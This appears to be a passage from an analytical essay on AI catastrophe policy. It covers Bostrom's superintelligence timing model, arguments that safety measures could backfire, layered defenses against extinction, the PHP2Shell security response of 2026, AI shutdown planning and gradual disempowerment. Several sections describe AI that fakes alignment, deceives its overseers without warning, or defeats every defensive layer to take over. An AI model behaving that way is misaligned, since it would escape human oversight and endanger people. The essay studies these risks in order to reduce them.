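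Finally, a pause might never end. Officials who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A worldwide ban would also need a powerful enforcement system, which could become a tool of oppression.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause:

- A leading company could use up its own lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months.
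- A government moratorium could last longer, with a greater chance of bad rules, military exemptions and overstaying its purpose.
- An international ban could close the military loophole if inspectors could verify it. It is also the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to stop large training runs for a fixed time.

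One forum commenter objected that much of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop the growth of computing power, for example. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure of getting a good one. If a well-designed pause would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and a botched one would raise it by 5, the campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of a good one is above one in three. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his 14 dangers, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that pauses do more harm than good. He also allows that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

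### Whose deaths count

Bostrom's results depend most on whose interests he includes. Unusually for him, he takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only people who already exist. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live, and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

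*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains that philosophers have conflicting intuitions about whether it is bad not to create good lives. If people choose not to create someone who would have had a good life, nobody who exists is worse off, so the choice seems to harm no one. But future lives could contain the same love, knowledge and achievement that make present ones valuable.

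The timing rule can represent both views if m₀ stands for the yearly chance of losing whatever one cares about. For an individual, that is the chance of dying. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, it is the chance that something other than AI ends that future, and m₁ is close to zero. The table assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and r = 0.2. The last row also assumes that other extinction risks total 0.1 percent a year and that a successful launch removes them.

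| Whose interests count | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 33% | 2.1 years |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 11% | 7.7 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 7% | 9.6 years |
| All future generations | 0.1% | 0.5% | 23 years |

The first three rows show that people alive today have conflicting interests. The old and the sick gain from an early launch, as do people whose present lives are bad, because they have less to lose. Bostrom points out that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner. Many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly balances this.

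Even a little concern for future generations considerably lengthens the optimal wait before launching superintelligence. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 percent. Near the model's best date, waiting longer reduces the average person's life expectancy only slightly, so Bostrom's case against long delays is weaker than his tables suggest.

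Critics said he should have made this clearer. Jan Kulveit wrote on the forum that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out these wishes. Another commenter thought a view that is indifferent to human extinction should play no part in public decisions, and noted that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead.

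Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position, but thinks it may be one part of a sound view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, and spend far more on current services than on storing nuclear waste. He is probably right about the spending, but someone can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether any exist. The commenter's calculation shows how much difference a modest concern for future people makes.

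### The assumed benefits

Bostrom also assumes that a successful launch would quickly give everyone a very long and healthy life. Commenters replied that life-extending treatments might reach only the rich, or that the people who control the AI might keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. The model does not include outcomes worse than death, and adding them would lengthen the optimal wait.

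Smaller benefits have little effect on the timing. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average would be 176 years. The wait at r = 0.2 would then rise from 7.7 to 8.8 years. If success added 20 years for everyone, the wait would be 13 years. Bostrom acknowledged that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that launching can raise life expectancy even when the risk is high.

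The gains possible without superintelligence may matter more. Medicine might slow aging by itself or with the help of weaker AI, and one commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. He does calculate that if people became confident that deaths from aging would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face over 10. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has a reason to support longevity research.

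### Who gets to decide

Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that patients choose their own operations, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including those who refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of death by 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. He wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a permanent ban.

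Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He thinks this lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as mere results of a calculation, and he worries that the paper will encourage company leaders such as Amodei to race ahead. The worry is partly justified, because Bostrom states the surgery comparison as plain fact and ends with a slogan. But calling the paper an argument for full speed overlooks the pauses he recommends. In his models, launching at a 95 percent risk is the best choice only in special cases, such as when safety research is making no progress.

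In the forum, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that analyzing a choice is different from deciding who should make it. A doctor can work out the odds of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but no existing institution could ask the world's population to consent to a launch, and setting one up would take time that the models don't include. A long ban raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it would also impose a choice on people who are dying and might prefer to take the risk.

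## Can safety measures make a later failure worse?

A safeguard that lowers this year's chance of disaster without removing the danger may only postpone the disaster until AI is more powerful. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that under certain assumptions, such safeguards do more harm than good. They accept that AI could destroy humanity, and they offer the argument partly as a puzzle, challenging anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

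### The doomed rock climber

A climber is four feet up a cliff, and an onlooker is certain that she will eventually fall. The climber asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from much higher would kill her, so the onlooker shouldn't give her the chalk.

The AI version replaces height with power. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. In the deterministic version, people are certain that an AI system will fail, that the failure will be worse the more powerful the system is at the time, and that a proposed safety measure will postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful. If they are right, adopting the measure makes the outcome worse.

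The harm from a failure may also depend on things other than how powerful the AI is, so a more powerful AI sometimes does less harm when it fails than a weaker one would. The non-deterministic version of the argument allows for this. It still assumes that AI is certain to fail at some point, but its other premises are about averages. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the outcome to be, and they expect AI to be more powerful at that point if they adopt the safety measure. The last premise is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

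The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, since sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make next year's scalpels more dangerous. It also doesn't apply to halting AI development. A commenter in *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that safety advocates mainly want a halt, which is more like telling the climber to stay four feet off the ground. Cappelen and colleagues say their conclusion might support banning some AI research.

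### When a lower risk raises the expected damage

Suppose that a failure in the first year would do damage of 1, and that this damage grows by a fraction g every year. Each year, the chance of failure is q. If nothing fails, there is a chance s that people permanently remove the danger, for example by solving alignment. The expected damage is then

D = q/(1 − (1 + g)(1 − q)(1 − s)).

The table gives damage as a multiple of what a failure in the first year would do. In this example, the damage a failure would do grows by 30 percent a year (g). If nobody can remove the danger, failure is certain in the long run. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 30 to 25 percent then only delays it, and the expected damage rises from 3.3 to 10. But if there is a 30 percent yearly chance of removing the danger, the same cut lowers the expected damage from 0.83 to 0.79.

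| Assumption | Expected damage, 30% yearly chance of failure | Expected damage, 25% yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure certain, damage grows without limit | 3.3 | 10 |
| Damage grows from 10,000 deaths to 8 billion, then stops | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Damage grows from a tenth of humanity to everyone, then stops | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| The first failure already kills everyone | 1 | 1 |
| 10% yearly chance of removing the danger, no limit on damage | 1.7 | 2.0 |
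| 30% yearly chance of removing the danger, no limit on damage | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| The first failure already kills everyone, 10% yearly chance of removal | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With a 10 percent yearly chance of removal, the cut lowers the chance that AI ever fails from 81 to 77 percent, but expected damage still rises. So the fact that failure isn't certain doesn't refute the argument alone. If damage can grow without limit, the cut lowers expected damage only when the yearly chance of removal, s, is greater than g/(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate of damage. That threshold is about 23 percent here. If damage grew by only 5 percent a year, a 5 percent yearly chance of removal would be enough.

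Assuming that damage grows without limit also produces strange results. If people cut the yearly chance of failure to 23 percent but could never remove the danger, the expected damage would be infinite, even though failure would come after about four years on average. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that damage has a maximum, because an AI could torture people forever instead of killing them. They add that if it does have one, their argument applies only until a failure might kill everyone. The argument is therefore weakest for the systems that people fear most, because delay can't make a failure that kills everyone any worse, and even a small chance of removing the danger makes the safeguard worthwhile.

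The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits before it fails. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 30 to 25 percent delays failure by eight months on average but, in the table's second row, adds about 43,000 expected deaths. Even if failure were certain eventually, the cut would be worthwhile if AI saved more than about 64,000 lives a year until then. For comparison, road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

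### Can safety improve faster than the danger?

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety has to improve faster than the danger increases, because if disasters only become less frequent, the danger has longer to grow before the next one.

That condition is demanding, but it doesn't require perfect safety in any given year. If the chance of failure is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only 19 percent. Even if the potential damage grows by 30 percent a year, each year's expected damage is at least 35 percent lower than the previous year's.

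Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve this fast. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch. Engineers usually deal with this by combining safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven ways that safety techniques can fail, including sudden jumps in capability and systems that only pretend to be aligned, and many techniques may fail in the same ways. If a shared cause defeats every safeguard 5 percent of the time, adding more safeguards can't bring the risk below 5 percent. Bottlenecking is therefore a good reason to doubt claims of near-perfect safety, but risk could still keep falling as researchers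 find and fix the shared causes.

The second reason is the perfection barrier. Safety demands precision, like hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, which can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas any careless use of great power does damage. This argument is plausible for accidents. But precision can be as much of a problem for a hostile AI as for its overseers, because a plan to kill everyone has to defeat every defense and reach every refuge.

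AI could also help with safety, which might let safety keep pace with the danger. The third reason, equilibrium fluctuation, is that the balance between them would still shift from time to time. Safety measures may usually prevail, but one lapse is enough for a disaster, and a later lapse would be worse because the danger would have grown along with the safety measures. This argument holds if lapses keep happening at the same rate forever. But they could become rarer, and the contest between safety and danger could end if people stopped making AI more powerful or found a lasting way to control it.

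### Softening the fall

Cappelen and colleagues use "mitigation" to mean measures that limit the damage after a failure. They raise the same three objections to it and add that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a stone, but flattening the ripple takes very precise intervention.

They also argue that mitigation can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. In their example, a failure certain to come after five years does damage of 3.7. If it is equally likely to come now or after ten years, the average wait is the same, but the expected damage is 7.4. The mathematics is correct, but they give no evidence that real mitigation makes failure less predictable. A measure that halves the damage would be worthwhile even if it delayed failure by up to two and a half years.

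They concede that if someone fixed handles to the cliff, the climber would be less likely to fall and could grab one on the way down, so she might be safer even though she climbed higher. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk, which only improves her grip. Keeping a model out of critical systems, for example, makes a serious failure less likely and limits the damage if one happens.

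### Beyond the first failure

The third reply, holism, is that people should judge a safety measure by everything that follows from it, not only by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

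They reply that nobody can be so sure about later disasters, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is a good answer, because the effect wouldn't have to be large. If losing the village would reduce the chance of a successful attack on the town by more than about 7 percentage points, saving the village would lead to more deaths on average.

On another version of holism, people learn from failures, perhaps more from serious ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. But what people learn from one climb can make the next one safer, so this answer doesn't address the role of learning. People can also learn from small, early failures, though, so this version isn't clearly a reason to prevent them.

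Finally, holists can argue that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues say that every possible benefit is matched by a possible harm, such as a cure for cancer by a new virus. But the two don't have to be equally likely, and the earlier calculation shows that fairly modest benefits could change the result.

### The follow-up and its critics

Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. The University of Hong Kong's catalog shows no citations of it in Scopus, a database of academic papers. Philosophers have mostly responded to a follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom co-wrote the first paper.

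The follow-up describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban such AI, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people could detect and disable the systems that would. If each of these has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it fail, the chance of destruction is about 6 percent. The follow-up also says that if all four are going to fail, people should want the end to come later. This fits the case where the damage can't get any worse, so delay only helps.

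But the follow-up paper still argues that safeguards can backfire. In its hypothetical example, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels a need to ban stronger AI. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. The paper recommends putting more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using accidents to win support for a ban.

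This argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on failure being certain. It does depend on the accident producing a lasting ban, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. The authors note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, while cars remain legal despite the deaths they cause. None of the successful examples has lasted anywhere near the thousands of years they have in mind. The AI break-ins of 2026 had produced no new binding rule by early December.

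Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also point out that companies can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a large one may come too late, and that a deceptive AI may give no warning. People who did nothing to prevent an accident would also have trouble using it to argue for safety. In a reply from December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, only working harder to use accidents to bring about policy changes. This answers most of the ethical objection but gives up the original conclusion that people should withhold safety measures.

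Another critic, Rory Svarc, argues that the follow-up doesn't show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. The authors reply that they meant their arguments to show only that alignment is less likely to succeed, not that it will fail. That is enough to support a warning about AI, but the climbing argument needs a much stronger claim.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

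Safety measures could also do harm by making AI advance faster. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. It is a leading alignment technique, and Sterri and Skjelbred say it was arguably crucial to making AI useful enough to sell. But companies already wanted obedient assistants. They might soon have found this method or another without safety researchers, and nobody knows how much time the technique saved them.

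In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues more generally that company leaders and governments may hold back an AI system while it has problems they can understand. Solving those problems brings its release forward, which leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't notice. Dai therefore thinks it is more valuable to make hidden problems visible than to solve visible ones. He also summarizes Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve problems in current models to learn what they need for harder ones.

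Several commenters doubted that visible problems delay releases. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". A single contract doesn't prove this, but if companies release flawed systems anyway, fixing the flaws makes the systems safer without speeding up their release.

Cutting the risk of failure could stop being worthwhile if it makes damage grow even slightly faster. In the example with a 30 percent yearly chance of removing the danger, this happens if damage grows by 33 percent a year instead of 30.

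### Do safeguards breed complacency?

Most of the evidence that safeguards make people careless comes from outside AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman linked seat belt laws to more aggressive driving, and a 2004 study that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to rougher play. In 1982 Gerald Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and behave less carefully when a safety device lowers their risk below it.

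According to *Alignment Backfire*, the change in driving only partly offset the protection from seat belts. The comparison with AI is also loose, because drivers and hockey players respond to risks they can feel, while AI companies impose much of their risk on other people and may never have had a target level of risk.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The model does not estimate how often a safeguard backfires in practice.

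Misleading safety scores could cause complacency about AI. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some safety tests closely track a model's general ability, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. The public might then feel safer while the model became more dangerous. The correlation doesn't show that anyone has become complacent, or that safety research caused the gain in capability. *Safetywashing* recommends that designers of new safety tests report how closely the scores track general ability.

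## What can be done once a disaster is under way?

When a safeguard fails, people may still be able to stop the damage from spreading, and if they can't, some of them may survive and rebuild. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defense in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible.

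A threat causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability of doing so is

p = c · g · e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that. If these are 10, 30 and 20 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.6 percent. Halving any one of them halves the total to 0.3 percent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people should compare relative improvements rather than percentage points. Taking five points off a single layer would lower the total risk to 0.3 percent for prevention, 0.5 percent for response or 0.45 percent for resilience. Money is best spent wherever the next halving of risk costs least. For example, nobody can do much to contain the effects of a large asteroid after it hits, so the money should go to deflecting it or to securing food supplies. For most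 threats, each layer gets harder to improve as people work on it, so a large budget should cover all three.

### When one cause weakens every layer

The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at another airport forced planes to divert. The extra traffic meant that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, which had protected them from collisions. Two planes then collided on the runway.

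A hostile and capable AI could do this to all three layers. It could deceive the developers who test it, disrupt the communications that a response depends on, and then look for survivors. Suppose a threat of unknown kind has a 5 percent chance of being such an AI, which would get past each layer 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that other threats get through less often, so that the layers' overall failure rates are still 10, 30 and 20 percent. The chance of extinction is then 3.9 percent, more than six times the earlier figure.

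The formula still works, but g and e have to be the chances of failure against threats that have already got past the earlier layers. Once prevention has failed, the probability that the threat is the hostile AI rises from 5 to 45 percent. The correct values are therefore 10, 55 and 70 percent. Preparing for ordinary disasters also helps much less than it seems to. Halving the chance that resilience fails against each threat other than the AI would lower the total only from 3.9 to 3.8 percent.

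Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they haven't modeled interactions between layers, but they recognize that a deliberate opponent poses a special problem. A pandemic might never reach isolated peoples or submarine crews, while an opponent who wants to leave no survivors can anticipate where people will hide. One example they give is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

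Their framework is about extinction, so it is less informative about permanent disempowerment. Underground shelters could keep people alive without giving them any influence over what happens above ground. Prevention and recovery may also rely on the same institutions and infrastructure, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so the loss of a working government could weaken both.

### Anticipation and resilience

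Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means keeping the capacity to cope with whatever happens and learn from it. Wildavsky, a political scientist, thought that societies relied too much on anticipation, because most of the dangers they guard against never arrive and the dangers that do arrive are often surprises. Money spent on the wrong precaution is then unavailable for the actual problem.

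Suppose one of 100 possible disasters will happen and would do 100 units of damage. A government can either prevent 20 of them completely or build up general reserves that halve the damage from any of them. If it has no idea which disaster is coming, prevention leaves expected damage of 80 units and the reserves leave 50. Prevention is better only if forecasters include the actual disaster among their 20 more than half the time.

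This reasoning assumes that half the damage is half as bad. If a disaster that does damage of 40 would still end civilization, the reserves achieve nothing, and preventing even 20 of the 100 is better. Resilience therefore suits unforeseen dangers only if people can survive them. Wildavsky's advice fits fraud, faulty medical software and most cyberattacks much better than it fits a superintelligence that nobody can control.

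### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server without a password. In the more serious flaw, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid.

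The response started slowly but finished fast. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from a security audit. Nobody knew then how to use it in an attack, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure."

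The dispute ended on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault. Calif's researchers had used AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The foundation made the repair its top priority from that day, and it was ready 71 days later. Companies that host large numbers of websites received it before the public did.

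The secrecy broke down just before the release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and that another security company released software containing the fix several hours early, which let attackers study it. The maintainers brought their announcement forward by a day. According to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026), security agencies told organizations to install the fix or take their systems offline. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites down, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access.

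Attackers had started even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the fixes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research group had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by October 26. Attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

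Within days, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a suspected China-linked group that had used AI to help build its attack. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) describes what appears to be the same breach and reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. Two weeks after the fixes came out, nearly 30 million servers still didn't have them, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). In late November, a new flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026).

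### Why the response mostly worked

Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. Some attacks succeeded, so the danger was real, but we can't tell from them how many servers attackers would have taken over if the large hosting companies had not been warned in advance. Whittaker had expected a wave of break-ins, and attributes the milder outcome to both the coordinated release and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

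The defenders' most important advantage was that people who wanted to fix the flaws found a working attack about ten weeks before the public knew about it. AI may make such head starts less reliable. If attackers have a constant daily chance of finding the same flaw and would take a year on average, they have an 18 percent chance of finding it within 71 days. If AI cuts the average to three months, the chance rises to 54 percent. Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day, so several groups with similar tools may well find a flaw at about the same time.

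Defenders also knew what they were trying to achieve. PHP's developers knew how the program should handle memory, so they could write a correction and test it. The flaw didn't change while they worked, and once they had a fix, thousands of organizations could install it without understanding it.

A loss of control over AI might offer none of these advantages. Developers know of no fix that would make a misaligned superintelligence safe, although they could return to an older model if they still controlled the computers. The system might discover its opportunity before anyone else did, and it could change its behavior as people responded. PHP's maintainers used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws and check reports. If the danger came from such a model, defenders would have to give up some of their best tools or decide which ones they still trusted.

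Switching off was also easy in October, because a news site can close for a day without lasting harm and its owner can decide to do that alone. But an organization can't switch a system off quickly if it doesn't know where it uses it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they even ran PHP.

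### Who could switch off an AI system?

An emergency plan has to specify who detects the problem, who decides what to do, what they can switch off and how fast. These details differed between the AI break-ins that companies disclosed in July 2026 and the PHP flaws.

| Question | PHP flaws | AI break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Outside researchers who were checking the code | Hugging Face, one of the targets, then OpenAI days later; Anthropic took up to four months to find its own cases |
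| Who decided? | PHP's maintainers, then the owner of each site | The companies that ran the models |
| What could they switch off? | Individual websites | Tests and an unreleased model |
| What would have been out of reach? | Servers that nobody maintains | Any copy of a model outside the company's control |

For AI, detection was by far the slowest step. Anthropic obeyed the US government's June order within hours, so a faster off switch would have made almost no difference to the break-ins involving its models. Better monitoring would have helped, as would requiring the victim of an attack to alert every AI company whose models might be responsible.

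Existing reporting rules only partly deal with this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes four months to notice an incident could still report it on time.

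Governments and research institutes have begun to rehearse for AI emergencies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 experts from government and industry talked through an imaginary emergency. The agency held another exercise that September and published a playbook in January 2025. The playbook helps companies and agencies share information about attacks on AI systems, but it is voluntary and doesn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

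*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research institute RAND, covers detection, escalation to people with authority, and containment. It recommends that governments and companies agree in advance on warning signs and on who alerts whom. RAND has also run an exercise called "Robot Insurgency," in which players take the roles of senior American officials during a series of cyberattacks. They have to act before they know whether a foreign government or an uncontrolled AI is responsible. Retaliating against an innocent country could start a war and lose the help of a government whose data centers might also need to be shut down.

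Emergency exercises can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, which is easy to fix before a disaster. They are weaker evidence of how officials would behave under real pressure, when a shutdown would cost money and the company involved might deny that anything was wrong.

Officials don't need to be certain before they order a brief shutdown. Suppose switching off a widely used AI system for a day costs $50 million, and leaving it on would do $5 billion of damage if the alarm is real. The shutdown is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. But if hospitals and power companies have come to depend on the system and a day without it costs $2 billion, the chance has to be above 40 percent. Keeping manual alternatives lowers the cost of a shutdown, which helps officials act on weaker evidence.

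A plan also has to work during the emergency it is meant for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing instructions for a power failure on computers. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to send officials the plan only through software that the suspect system can read or alter. Printed instructions and telephone lines that don't depend on AI would cost little. Governments also need legal authority that is ready to use, as it was in June.

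### When the disaster is slow

Emergency plans take effect only when someone recognizes an emergency, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a way that people could lose control without one. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people cared to repeat them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want.

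This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company may replace its managers with AI to keep up with its competitors, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of workers may depend less on its citizens' cooperation. These changes reinforce one another, because owners of automated companies can spend their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its operator wants would not be enough, because the operators face these pressures too.

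People have protections that don't depend on their usefulness. Pensioners keep their votes and property after they stop working, and most democracies treat them reasonably well. Citizens who lived on the income from AI might be in a similar position. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and people staff the courts and police forces that enforce pensioners' rights. Nobody knows how well those rights would last if AI also did most of the work of the courts and police.

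People can hand over decisions to an AI system without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Reversing a country's dependence on AI could become too expensive well before it is physically impossible to switch the AI off. Suppose reversal would cost 10 units today, and the people who might want it could afford 40. If the cost grows by 20 percent a year as human skills disappear, they can afford it for another 7.6 years. If their wealth and influence also shrink by 10 percent a year, they have only 4.8 years. Slowing the growth in cost to 10 percent a year, with their wealth and influence still shrinking, would extend that to 6.9 years. No visible event would mark the day reversal became unaffordable, and the AI might be working very well at the time.

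The figures are invented, but a government could try to measure the two rates. It could count how many people can still do a job without AI, and test how long an office takes to return to manual work. The office would lose some output during the test, as it does during a fire drill. The test would also show which systems people can no longer replace, early enough to train someone to do so.

Finding the problem wouldn't remove the competitive pressure behind it. A company that kept a second, human staff would have higher costs than its rivals, and a country that did so might grow more slowly. Governments could require human alternatives in courts, elections, the armed forces and basic services, where losing control would matter most, and leave other businesses free to automate. Even that may need agreements between countries if generals believe relying on human decisions would lose them a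 war.

### Is resilience the neglected defense?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI affects society. They therefore want governments to reform institutions rather than defend the present ones or plan around superintelligence.

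Resilience has practical advantages under this view. Better computer security helps against any attacker, whichever company's model the attacker uses, including models people have already downloaded, and whether or not forecasters predicted the attack. Like the measures the Institute for Progress recommends, it would be useful even if the danger from AI proved small.

The PHP case supports the claim of neglect. Most of the web relied on a small group of developers who had the necessary knowledge and spent much of their time on false leads. The PHP Foundation says the security team published 15 flaws between July 1 and mid-October but also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every fix. According to Whittaker, the number of reports is rising while the number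 of contributors stays about the same, and large technology companies don't pay in proportion to their use. Paying a few more developers might have shortened the response by months at very little cost.

A neglected defense isn't necessarily an effective one, though. By the halving rule, money should go to resilience if a halving costs less there than elsewhere. That seems likely for cyberattacks and disease, but is much less clear for an opponent that adapts.

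An opponent that can search for weak points is harder to defend against than a storm or an accident. Suppose a country has ten vital systems, and each would withstand 90 percent of attacks. An accident that strikes one of them at random causes a failure 10 percent of the time, but an opponent who can try all ten has a 65 percent chance of finding one that fails. If the country improves every system until it withstands 99 percent of attacks, a random accident causes a failure 1 percent of the time, and the opponent still succeeds almost 10 percent of the time. An opponent that learns from its failures would do better, and recovery is little help if the opponent can attack again before people finish rebuilding.

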